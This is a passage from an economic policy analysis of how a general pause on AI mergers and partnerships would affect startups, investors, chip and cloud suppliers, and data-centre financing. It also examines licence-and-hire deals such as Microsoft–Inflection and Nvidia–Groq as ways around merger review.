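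Whether a startup is better off after a failed deal can depend on when its value is measured. Visa abandoned its $5.3 billion purchase of the payments company Plaid in January 2021, after the Justice Department sued. Investors valued Plaid at $13.4 billion three months later but at $6.1 billion in 2025. Google's $23 billion plan to buy Wiz fell through in 2024, when regulatory approval looked difficult, and Google later bought the company for $32 billion. Manus raised more than $500 million soon after its sale to Meta was undone. All of these companies were growing when their deals failed, so they are a poor guide to what happens to a startup that is running out of money.

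### A 12-month pause on SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

The effects of a pause on each group are easier to see in a deal that closed. The San Francisco startup Anysphere owns Cursor, an AI coding assistant. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the AI developer xAI. In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to "work together" with it, according to the Associated Press (2026). It committed to the purchase in June, days after listing its own shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that the deal closed on 14 August, on the schedule SpaceX had given.

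If a general pause had delayed the closing by a year, to August 2027, Cursor's owners would have lost about $5.5 billion on their $60 billion, at a discount rate of 10%. SpaceX would have gained about as much by paying later, so most of the loss would have been a transfer between two groups of investors. The public would have lost only the benefits of what the delay kept the two companies from building together.

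Cursor's owners stood to lose more if their deal collapsed. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that SpaceX would owe Cursor a $10 billion break-up fee in cash if the purchase failed. That was a sixth of the $60 billion price, compared with a twentieth for Adobe's fee. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025. Adding the fee brings that to about $39 billion, which is $21 billion less than SpaceX had agreed to pay. The true gap was probably smaller, since Cursor was growing quickly.

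A pause would not by itself have triggered the $10 billion payment, because it would have postponed SpaceX's purchase of Cursor without ending it. SpaceX would probably have owed the money only if the agreement had expired or SpaceX had backed out. If the payment was a break-up fee, a ban on deals would not have stopped SpaceX from paying it. If it was the price of a partnership, as the terms announced in April suggest, a pause that covered partnerships might have blocked both the payment and the purchase. Cursor could then have been left without a buyer, the payment or access to SpaceX's chips.

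The four founders became billionaires when the deal closed. They could have borne a delay more easily than anyone else involved, and they would have kept control of the company for another year. A delay would have been riskier for employees with shares. Many employees of a successful startup have most of their savings in shares that they cannot easily sell, and those who want to leave may have to give up their stake to take a new job. A tender offer could have helped them, but merger agreements often forbid the target to arrange one without the buyer's consent.

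A year's delay in selling a startup lowers early investors' annual return even if the price stays the same. A fund that makes five times its money in five years earns 38% a year. If it has to wait a sixth year, it earns 31%. That is still a very good return, but pension funds and universities compare annual returns when they decide which venture funds to back. They also get their cash a year later, so they have less to put into new startups in the meantime. The effect would be small for one sale and much larger if every AI startup had to wait at once.

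Smaller startups that Cursor wanted to buy could have suffered most relative to their size. Cursor acquired Graphite in December 2025 and announced that it would buy Firetiger the day before SpaceX's deal closed. A general pause would probably have stopped the sale of Firetiger too. A small company with a few months' cash can't wait a year as easily as one with a $60 billion offer. An exemption for small purchases, similar to the EU's draft innovation shield, would avoid much of this harm.

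Startups that write software with Cursor would have waited longer for the cheaper and more capable models it promised from the deal, but they would have kept a tool whose owner had less reason to favour one developer's models. The Associated Press notes that Cursor relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while also competing with both companies.

The two theories give opposite predictions for startups that compete with Cursor. A pause that covered partnerships would have kept Cursor from getting SpaceX's computing capacity for a year. A pause would also have stopped these startups from selling themselves to another large company. They should have found it easier to raise money under the kill-zone theory and harder under entry for buyout. The kill-zone theory looks weak here because SpaceX was not the dominant company in AI coding. The Next Web describes the deal as part of Musk's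 attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a pause might have protected those two more than any startup.

### How to test the two theories

Suppose a government paused only sales of startups above $500 million. Startups worth slightly more and slightly less than that would be alike in most ways, so a gap in their later funding would be good evidence of the pause's effect. Researchers would have to check for founders who kept their price just under the limit.

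They should also separate startups that compete with the largest companies from those whose products complement the large companies' own. If funding for the competitors rose when the government announced the pause, that would support the kill-zone theory. If funding fell most for startups whose likely buyers the pause covered, that would support entry for buyout. Both could happen in the same year, and the pause would then mainly change what founders build. A study by Eisfeld, which Koski and colleagues cite, hints at this effect. It found that the chance of being acquired brought more startups into software markets but made the startups less varied.

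Researchers could get better evidence than the Figma and iRobot cases without waiting for a pause. They could follow every startup whose sale the US agencies challenged between 2020 and 2023, match each with a similar one whose sale went through, and compare revenue, jobs and payments to each class of shareholder over five years. The sample would have only fourteen cases, but it would include little-known startups. The hardest part would be finding deals that companies never proposed because they expected a challenge.

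To separate the effects of merger enforcement from those of interest rates, researchers could compare the United States with Europe, where rates rose over much the same period but merger policy changed differently. Woodward and Blosser (2026) collected the number, type and value of European exits from 2015 through 2024 for a CCIA report, *An Analysis of the Performance of European Venture Capital-Funded Startups*. If startup sales fell as much in Europe as in the United States after 2021, the CCIA's complaint about US enforcement would be much weaker. If US sales fell much further, especially among startups that the largest US companies would normally have bought, the complaint would look much stronger.

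## Effects on chip makers, cloud companies and data-centre builders

Most of the money in frontier AI partnerships goes into chips and data centres, so a general pause would affect the companies that supply them as well as startups. Typically, a chip maker or cloud company invests in a developer, which commits to buy chips or cloud capacity for years ahead. Lenders then finance new data centres because they expect the developer's payments to cover the debt. The cost of a pause depends largely on how many of these steps have been completed when it begins.

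### How lenders paid for Anthropic's Google chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. The chips are part of a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Anthropic's revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year, so it could not simply buy them.

Instead, Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. The racks are the lenders' security if Anthropic stops paying.

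Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Most of the protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without protection pays 8.5%. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost $660 million more a year. Broadcom's promise saves at most that much, because the protected lenders are also repaid first, which lowers the rate too.

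The buildings have separate financing. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, will rent and sublet to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In return for doing so at one site, Lake Mariner, Google received the right to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

Lenders release the money for chips in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. A pause on new agreements only would not affect this deal, but one that also stopped companies from carrying out signed agreements could leave Anthropic with finished buildings and too few chips to fill them.

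Broadcom also lends to Anthropic more directly. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of promissory notes in place of rent on chips it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Critics use the term "circular financing" for arrangements like this, in which a supplier lends its customer the money to pay it.

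### What suppliers have invested and what developers owe them

Anthropic disclosed many of its commitments when it filed to list its shares. By early November 2026 it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

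Anthropic may never spend all of the $895.4 billion it has committed to AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of this depends on conditions or comes with a right to cancel. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029 with SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that either company can cancel that agreement on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

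The contracts with the three largest cloud companies are much firmer. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion even if it does not use the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The cloud companies still have to build and deliver that capacity before they are paid.

These companies have also invested in Anthropic. Zinner reports that Amazon bought $5 billion of shares in 2026, on top of its earlier $8 billion. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists up to $20 billion more from Amazon, and earlier promises of up to $10 billion from Nvidia and up to $5 billion from Microsoft.

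OpenAI is still privately owned and publishes no comparable list. The OpenAI figures in the table come from company announcements or newspaper reports between September 2025 and February 2026, and later agreements may have changed them.

| Supplier | Investment in OpenAI | OpenAI's purchases | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Chips, largely through cloud companies | Up to $10 billion | Chips, through cloud companies |
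| Microsoft | Stake of about 27% | $250 billion | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion | About $138 billion | $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more | At least $110.0 billion |
| Google | None announced | Cloud contract of undisclosed value | $10 billion in 2026 on top of earlier stakes, and up to $20 billion more | At least $121.3 billion, plus part of a later TPU order worth $125 billion to $150 billion |
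| Oracle | None announced | About $300 billion | None announced | Not a main supplier |

Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic are much smaller than Anthropic's purchases from them. If Amazon invested the full $33 billion in the table, that would equal 30% of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon. Google's $30 billion in new money would equal about 25% of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors, so the arrangement is only partly circular.

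The real circular share is harder to measure because the cloud companies also buy Anthropic's models. Cen and colleagues point out that such loops can be a sign of a healthy industry or a way to inflate companies' market value. Which it is depends on whether enough customers outside the loop want the product.

### When exclusivity protects investment and when it shuts out rivals

In an exclusive partnership, a developer may promise to buy all its compute from one supplier, as OpenAI once did with Microsoft, or a supplier may reserve scarce capacity for one developer.

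Exclusivity can encourage a supplier to build something of little use to anyone else. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion but is worth only $4 billion to any other tenant, because few developers have software that runs well on its chips. Once it is built, the developer can threaten to leave unless the owner cuts the price, and the owner is better off accepting anything above $4 billion. Economists call this hold-up. An owner who expects it will not build, so a binding contract can benefit both sides. If another tenant would pay $9 billion, the owner could lose at most $1 billion and needs far less protection.

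However, a supplier can often get this protection without exclusivity. Anthropic's minimum payments protect Google, Amazon and Microsoft at the same time. Anthropic can also divide its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using software that took years to build (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Exclusivity is easier to defend when a supplier shares something a competitor could use, such as confidential plans for its next chip.

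Foreclosure becomes a risk when a supplier owns part of a developer. A cloud company that refuses to sell compute to a rival developer loses the profit on that sale, but its own stake gains value. The refusal pays when

s × g > m

Here s is the cloud company's share of the developer it has invested in, g is the extra profit that developer earns because its rival lacks compute, and m is the profit the cloud company gives up by refusing the sale.

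Suppose g is $5 billion and m is $1 billion. A 15% stake, about the most that Google's agreement normally allows it to hold in Anthropic, would gain $750 million, so refusing would not be profitable. A 27% stake, like Microsoft's in OpenAI, would gain $1.35 billion, so refusing would be profitable. But if compute is scarce, the cloud company can sell the same capacity to someone else, and m might fall to $200 million. Refusing would then be profitable even with the 15% stake, provided the rival could not easily find compute elsewhere.

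Scarcity therefore strengthens the case against exclusivity. It makes shutting out a rival cheaper, and the owner needs less protection because an empty site is easier to fill. Exclusivity is easiest to justify when the site suits only one customer, other developers can find capacity elsewhere, and the contract lasts no longer than the owner needs to recover its costs. It is much harder to justify when a supplier with a stake in one developer reserves standard chips for that developer while others urgently need them.

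Evidence suggests that compute has been scarce. Anthropic stated in its filing that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. According to an internal cloud-company document quoted in the FTC's partnership study, steep discounts for a few large customers were "driving hoarding behavior". This gives authorities a good reason to ask why a minimum payment would not be enough, though it does not make every exclusive deal harmful.

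### What an idle data centre costs

A pause is most expensive when it leaves a finished site empty. In a hypothetical example, a data centre costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for chips. The owner borrowed 70% of the total at 8% interest and writes off the chips evenly over five years.

If the site sits idle for a year, interest on the $7 billion debt comes to $560 million and the chips lose $1.2 billion in value. The total is $1.76 billion, or about $147 million a month. The owner pays only the interest in cash, but the loss in value matters because it leaves less time to earn back the price of the chips.

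Most of that loss disappears if the owner finds another tenant. Suppose the search takes two months and the new tenant pays 90% of the rent needed to cover interest and depreciation. Over the remaining ten months the owner recovers $1.32 billion, which cuts the loss to $440 million. The public may lose even less, because someone is still using the chips.

The cost of a pause depends just as much on when it begins. If it began after the owner had finished the $4 billion building but before it had bought any chips, a year's interest would be only $224 million. The owner could also buy newer chips a year later.

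SpaceX has shown that the owner of a large data centre can find other users for it. Ageing equipment and slow connections between chips limited how well its Memphis data centres could train its own AI, according to The Next Web's *FTC clears Musk to acquire SpaceX alumni startup Mesh* (2026). SpaceX rented capacity to others instead, and by June 2026 it had signed agreements worth more than $80 billion with Anthropic, Google and the developer Reflection AI.

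A data-centre builder might not be able to lease to a replacement tenant during a general pause. If the pause covered all large compute contracts, the replacement tenant could not sign either. Even if it covered only partnerships that included shares or exclusivity, many sites might come onto the market at once and push rents down. A pause on a single deal avoids both problems, because the rest of the market can absorb the spare capacity.

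### Who would gain and who would lose

Cloud companies that depend on one developer would probably lose the most. Oracle's plans depend unusually heavily on OpenAI, with which it has a reported $300 billion contract. If OpenAI could not accept new investment during a pause, Oracle would face a higher risk of not being paid, even though the contract was already in force.

Share prices on 14 October 2026 give a rough idea of which companies are exposed. After Anthropic reported slower revenue growth, the AI cloud company CoreWeave fell about 15%, its competitor Nebius 10% and Oracle 9% (吕, 2026, *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*). US inflation figures were also higher than expected that day, so Anthropic's results explain only part of the drop.

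Suppliers with many customers could bear a pause much more easily. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of the work customers have ordered from Amazon's cloud business but not yet paid for, according to Sean. Nvidia sells to nearly every large cloud company and developer, so while its chips are scarce, it could find other buyers for most of the chips left over from one blocked partnership.

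Google and Amazon could also gain as competitors of the developers they supply. They design their own chips and train their own models, so they do not need a partnership to get compute. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs". A pause would increase Google and Amazon's advantage over developers that rely on partnerships for compute.

A pause could hurt or help smaller cloud companies. Blodget (2026) writes in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that they have borrowed tens of billions of dollars expecting demand to keep growing fast, and that rising interest rates are making this debt more expensive. They need long contracts to persuade lenders to finance the next site. But if a pause stopped only exclusive deals with the largest cloud companies, developers would have to rent from someone else, and smaller suppliers might win business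 they could not get otherwise.

Developers that do not make their own chips would have fewer ways to secure cheap compute. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on short-term compute. A pause on long contracts would leave it paying the higher short-term prices for longer. It could also block Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to lease data centres itself and depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. A pause meant to keep developers independent could make Anthropic more dependent on those cloud companies, unless it exempted contracts that give the supplier no shares or exclusive rights.

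Construction firms usually get paid as they work, so a block could lose them the next project but not the money they have already earned. They are most exposed just before financing closes, when a developer has a site and permits but no money to build. If a power company has already built lines or substations for a site that then stays empty, its other customers may have to cover part of the cost. But large grid connections are scarce, so another user would probably want this one.

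### Nvidia and Arm

The best-known blocked deal in AI hardware is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to other chip makers. In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay the Japanese investment company SoftBank $40 billion for Arm. Many of Arm's customers competed with Nvidia and had built their products around Arm's designs, so they could not easily switch.

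In December 2021, the FTC sued to stop Nvidia's purchase of Arm. It argued that Nvidia could withhold new designs from competitors in data-centre and car chips, and could see confidential information they had given Arm. British and European authorities had also begun in-depth investigations, and the British review covered national security as well as competition. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, almost 17 months after announcing it. SoftBank kept $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance.

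Nvidia and Arm had warned the CMA that Arm would struggle to invest enough on its own. Arm announced job cuts of up to 15% within weeks after the deal collapsed, which at first seemed to support the warning. But in September 2023 Arm listed its shares at a valuation of about $54.5 billion. Nvidia kept its licence to Arm's technology and used it to design a data-centre processor called Grace. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

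This is reasonable evidence that Nvidia did not need to own Arm to benefit from its technology. Nvidia also used a licence in its later deal with Groq. The outcome does not prove that the merger would have been harmful, because nobody can know how Nvidia would have treated Arm's other customers.

SoftBank lost far more than the advance payment suggests. Nvidia had planned to pay $21.5 billion of the price in its own shares. If SoftBank had kept them until the end of 2025, they would have been worth roughly $330 billion, much more than all of Arm at that time. But this loss was mostly a transfer to Nvidia's other shareholders, who avoided giving up part of their company.

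### The quick clearance of Mesh Optical

The FTC reviewed Elon Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies much more quickly. Three former SpaceX engineers founded Mesh in 2025 to make devices that turn electrical signals into light, so chips in a data centre can exchange data faster. The Next Web reports that the FTC ended the 30-day waiting period early, on 24 June 2026.

Like Arm, Mesh supplies technology that AI data centres need. But it had announced its first large funding round only four months earlier, and established companies such as Broadcom and Coherent sell similar parts. SpaceX would gain little by refusing to supply Mesh's products to competitors, because they could buy elsewhere.

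A 12-month general pause would have treated the two purchases alike. It would have made little difference to the Arm purchase, since the ordinary review took longer than that, but it would have delayed Mesh technology that could help SpaceX fix the slow connections in its data centres. The early clearance of the Mesh deal shows that ordinary review can distinguish a small supplier with many competitors from one that a whole industry relies on, though it does not show that the deal will turn out well. The European Commission's unconditional clearance of Nvidia's Run:ai purchase also supports this conclusion about ordinary review.

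### Whether a pause would limit financial risk or set it off

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the scale of AI financing was making the global financial system more vulnerable. It estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

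The Bank also estimated these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure adds existing debt to leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, such as a promise to pay if another company defaults. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that it is not a forecast of losses. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and is concerned that trouble at one company could spread to others through these ties.

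A pause could reduce that risk by stopping suppliers from financing their own customers. If developers could buy only as much compute as their revenue and outside investors would support, lenders could judge demand more accurately. Fewer sites would then stand empty if AI revenue disappointed.

A pause on mergers and partnerships would not affect most of the borrowing that worries the Bank of England. Amazon, for example, can sell bonds to build a data centre without acquiring a company or finding a partner. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside sources, mostly as debt. A pause would mainly stop suppliers from buying shares in developers, which would remove money that can absorb losses and leave the debt in place.

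A pause would also leave developers with bills they had already agreed to pay. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but its largest compute bills are fixed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Still, Anthropic could probably get through a 12-month pause. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $70.7 billion due over the following year. A smaller developer that was counting on its next investment might miss its payments.

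Guarantees could then pass lenders' losses on to companies that sell chips. Suppose a developer defaults when a deal like the one for Anthropic's TPUs has $20 billion of protected debt outstanding. If the racks sell for $14 billion, the guarantor has to pay the remaining $6 billion. If several developers default at once and many used chips go on sale, the same racks might sell for only $8 billion, and the guarantor would owe $12 billion while its sales of new chips were falling.

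Governments could reduce this danger by exempting signed contracts and loans that lenders had already agreed to release in stages. But if companies expected an exemption, they would hurry to sign before the pause began, which could increase the borrowing the pause was meant to restrain. A government worried mainly about circular financing would do better to make companies disclose their guarantees and make banks hold more capital against AI loans. Those measures would apply to bonds and leases as well as partnerships, without forcing companies to leave finished data centres empty.

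## Whether companies would get round a pause by licensing and hiring

If a pause covered only acquisitions, large companies could still license another company's technology and hire its staff. Several have already made such deals for billions of dollars, generally without a merger filing in the United States.

### How technology and staff change hands without a filing

The large company offers jobs to the founders and engineers it wants, and they resign at about the same time. The startup grants the large company a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so the startup can still use the technology and license it to others. The startup may also promise not to sue over the loss of its staff. In return, it receives a large payment, much of which usually goes to its investors. It survives as a separate company, often with new managers and a different business.

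HSR filings cover purchases of shares and assets, not job contracts. A licence can count as an asset, but *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, Fridman's 2026 article in the University of Chicago Law Review, explains that the US agencies normally count it only if it is exclusive. An exclusive licence works much like a sale, because the owner can no longer offer the technology to anyone else. Guidelines from 2017 also let the agencies treat a licence as a merger if it is non-exclusive in name but exclusive in practice.

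The buyer loses little by accepting a non-exclusive licence, because two companies can use the same software at once and the people best able to improve the startup's version now work for the buyer. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes startups that such deals left "intact but not competitively viable". It also describes a second way round the rules, in which a buyer acquires securities that will later convert into voting shares and notifies the government only at conversion, when the competitor may already be gone.

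US rules forbid arrangements made to avoid a merger filing, and require the agencies to judge a deal by its substance. The agencies have seldom enforced these rules. In 2019 the FTC accused Canon and Toshiba of hiding the sale of a Toshiba subsidiary. Canon had paid $6 billion for a single non-voting share, while a shell company bought all the voting shares for $900. The two companies settled for $5 million, less than 0.1% of the price.

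### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, had raised more than $1.5 billion, and investors valued it at over $4 billion. In March 2024 its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan left for Microsoft with nearly all of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million, of which $620 million was for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue.

European authorities readily treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. According to Fridman, the European Commission stressed that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to replace Inflection in AI models and chatbots, and that Inflection had then moved to a different business. Germany's authority reached the same view but could not review the deal because Inflection had no substantial operations there. The seven countries that had asked the Commission to act withdrew their requests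 soon after the Illumina ruling.

Britain's CMA cleared the deal on its merits, but said that a group of employees can amount to a business if their know-how allows an activity to continue. Brazil's competition authority also ordered a review. The FTC opened an inquiry in 2024 and had published no findings by May 2026.

The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests that EU merger rules may miss deals that combine licensing and hiring, because neither is a merger by itself. The Commission considered the two together in the Inflection case, which largely resolves that concern. The local-activity requirement that kept Germany from reviewing the Inflection deal is a more serious gap.

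### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI prepares and labels the data that developers use to train models. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. The deal included no technology licence. News reports described Meta's shares as non-voting, which would explain why there was no HSR filing.

Scale's customers treated the investment as a takeover. Its largest customer, Google, left along with many others, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) from Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal. Within weeks Scale cut 200 full-time jobs and stopped working with 500 contractors. By December, one investor was describing the company as gutted.

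Scale's customers probably protected themselves better by leaving than a regulator could have protected them. A developer's orders for training data can reveal what it is trying to improve, and Meta's competitors had an obvious reason to keep that information from Meta. But they still lost a supplier, and Scale's remaining staff were harmed by a deal that had made Meta, their former chief executive's new employer, Scale's largest outside owner.

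### Nvidia and Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a model after training. On 24 December 2025 it announced that it would license its technology to Nvidia, which would also hire Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Early reports put the price at $20 billion, but Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. The Next Web suggests the higher figure may include the cost of hiring the staff, though nobody has confirmed this.

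In February, the three senators urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse such deals if they broke the law. In March, Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia whether it had chosen this type of deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Their U.S. Senate letter (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market for high-end data-centre graphics chips at roughly 90%. The market for inference chips was more competitive, and Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times as energy-efficient as graphics chips.

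OpenAI had been talking to Groq about using its chips, but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. This is the most concrete sign of lost competition in the three cases, although OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia anyway. In Nvidia's defense, it announced an inference processor based on Groq's technology within three months of the deal, perhaps sooner than Groq could have supplied it on the same scale.

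The Justice Department began investigating soon after the deal was announced and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The inquiry was still open when it became public on 9 September 2026. Nvidia replied that Groq's story was an example of "the American system working as designed". The Next Web reports that the department could seek fines but probably would not force Nvidia to undo the deal. Groq was trying to raise $650 million to rebuild.

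A fine for failing to file would hardly matter to Nvidia. Even at the maximum daily penalty, the fine for the 259 days between the announcement and the September reports would be about $14 million, less than 0.1% of the lower price.

### Avoiding review, saving time or wanting only the staff

The table lists nine of these deals, using figures from Fridman, the senators' letters and The Next Web. Joe Biden was president for the first four and Donald Trump for the other five.

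| Deal | Date | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all of about 70 staff |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed | Founders and nearly two-thirds of staff |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders and 30 staff |
| Amazon and Covariant | August 2024 | $380 million | Founders and about a quarter of staff |
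| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | More than $14 billion | Chief executive and some technical staff |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and research staff |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica | September 2025 | More than $900 million | At least the chief executive |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder, president and other staff |
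| Nvidia and Poolside | By September 2026 | $6 billion | 109 staff |

Fridman sees the licence prices as evidence that the companies were avoiding review. Licences for AI training data have cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year, and as of 2018 the largest up-front fee for a drug licence was $240 million. Paying $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence therefore looks like paying for a company. Fridman accepts that training data is a loose comparison. A buyer might also pay this much to keep the startup's investors from suing, even if it did not fear a regulator.

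Speed is another plausible motive for licensing and hiring instead of buying a company. A purchase has to wait for merger review, which can take a year or more. Google made its deal with Windsurf after OpenAI had tried and failed to buy the startup. During a long review, another bidder could have approached Windsurf's engineers.

Some buyers probably wanted only the staff. If Amazon needed only a quarter of Covariant's employees, it had little reason to take on the rest of the company. This explanation works less well for Inflection, where Microsoft hired almost everyone.

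A company that wanted only a few engineers would make the same deal with or without a pause. But a pause would give companies that wanted speed, or feared that an authority would object, a new reason to license and hire instead of buying startups.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that strict enforcement led companies to use such workarounds. Bloomberg's *FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson Talks Acquihires* (2026) reports him saying in January that technology companies no longer needed them to get deals through. In a June interview with MLex (2026), he said, "Stop trying to come up with clever ways to get around the antitrust laws."

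The table gives this explanation little support. Known payments came to about $3.7 billion under Biden and at least $40 billion under Trump. Much of that increase reflects the growth of AI spending, but a friendlier government did not end the practice. Ferguson told MLex that its continued growth "fills me with some alarm".

Ferguson's explanation could still be partly right. Investigations were unusually long in 2025, so companies may not have believed that enforcement had become easier, and most of the deals in the table came before the January remark. SpaceX also bought Cursor outright in 2026. But Nvidia's Poolside deal is not in the senators' March letter to the company, so it probably came after Ferguson told companies they could stop.

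### How companies respond to filing thresholds

Studies of ordinary mergers give better evidence of how companies respond to the limits of a filing rule. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann studied a 2001 change that raised the minimum deal size for an HSR filing from $15 million to $50 million. Among newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Companies proposed more of these mergers once the government was unlikely to notice them, and did not have to disguise them.

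In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), Kepler, Naiker and Stewart looked for signs that companies disguise mergers to avoid antitrust review. They found about 40% more deals than expected just below the value at which companies must report them. These deals often had terms that made it easier to assign a low price. Cunningham and colleagues found similar clustering among acquisitions in which the buyer's and target's drugs overlapped. These studies mostly concern small deals and how companies price them, so they cannot be used to predict how many billion-dollar AI purchases would become licences.

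They do help to show what avoidance would do to a general pause. Suppose a share v of harmful deals and a share w of harmless ones switch to a form that the pause does not cover. The decision rule for a general pause then becomes

p × d × (1 − v) × H > (1 − p) × (1 − w) × c × T

Here d is the chance that the pause stops a harmful deal that ordinary review would have missed, provided the deal does not switch to licensing and hiring. The other letters keep their earlier meanings. With the rule's invented figures and d at 0.6, a 12-month pause has an expected benefit of $300 million per deal and a cost of $216 million if no deals switch. If half of all deals switch, both amounts halve, so the pause still passes, with half the net benefit. If 60% of harmful deals and 20% of harmless ones switch, the benefit falls to $120 million and the cost to about $173 million, so the pause fails.

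The result depends on which companies most want to avoid the pause. Those with something to hide have a stronger motive, and Wollmann's finding about competitors is a reason to expect the less favourable result.

### Treating know-how as an asset

Fridman argues that US agencies could require filings for licence-and-hire deals without a new law. On this view, the buyer is acquiring assets, because the employees it hires bring the startup's know-how and business information with them.

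The best support comes from settlements in which the agencies made merging companies sell part of their business. These settlements often list know-how among the assets to be sold, and an FTC order to the food distributor US Foods included employees' "unwritten knowledge". Fridman reasons that if one company can sell such knowledge, another can acquire it. In 2015, a federal appeals court also let the FTC write a special filing rule for drug patents, so the agency might be able to write one for AI.

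Both arguments have weaknesses. Companies that want a merger approved may accept a broad definition of "asset" that a court would reject, and none of the settlements treats the employees themselves as assets. The 2015 ruling relied on *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court has since ended. The law firm Mintz found little guidance or litigation on the question (*AI Acquihires Under Fire*, 2026).

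ITIF's *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) opposes any such extension. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that these deals transfer only labour, which the HSR Act does not cover. It adds that licences and hiring seldom harm competition, and that the agencies can later challenge those that do. FTC commissioner Mark Meador agrees that the agency can examine unreported deals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). But ITIF's claim that such deals are no harder to undo than to prevent is unconvincing, because a court can cancel a licence but cannot make engineers return to their old jobs.

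Fridman would have the agencies consider how much the buyer pays in total, how many of the startup's people move, and whether the buyer takes over the startup's former business, so that ordinary hiring would not require a filing. Fridman claims that someone should have been able to check the existing deals before they went ahead, but does not claim that they were harmful.

### How a pause could cover these deals

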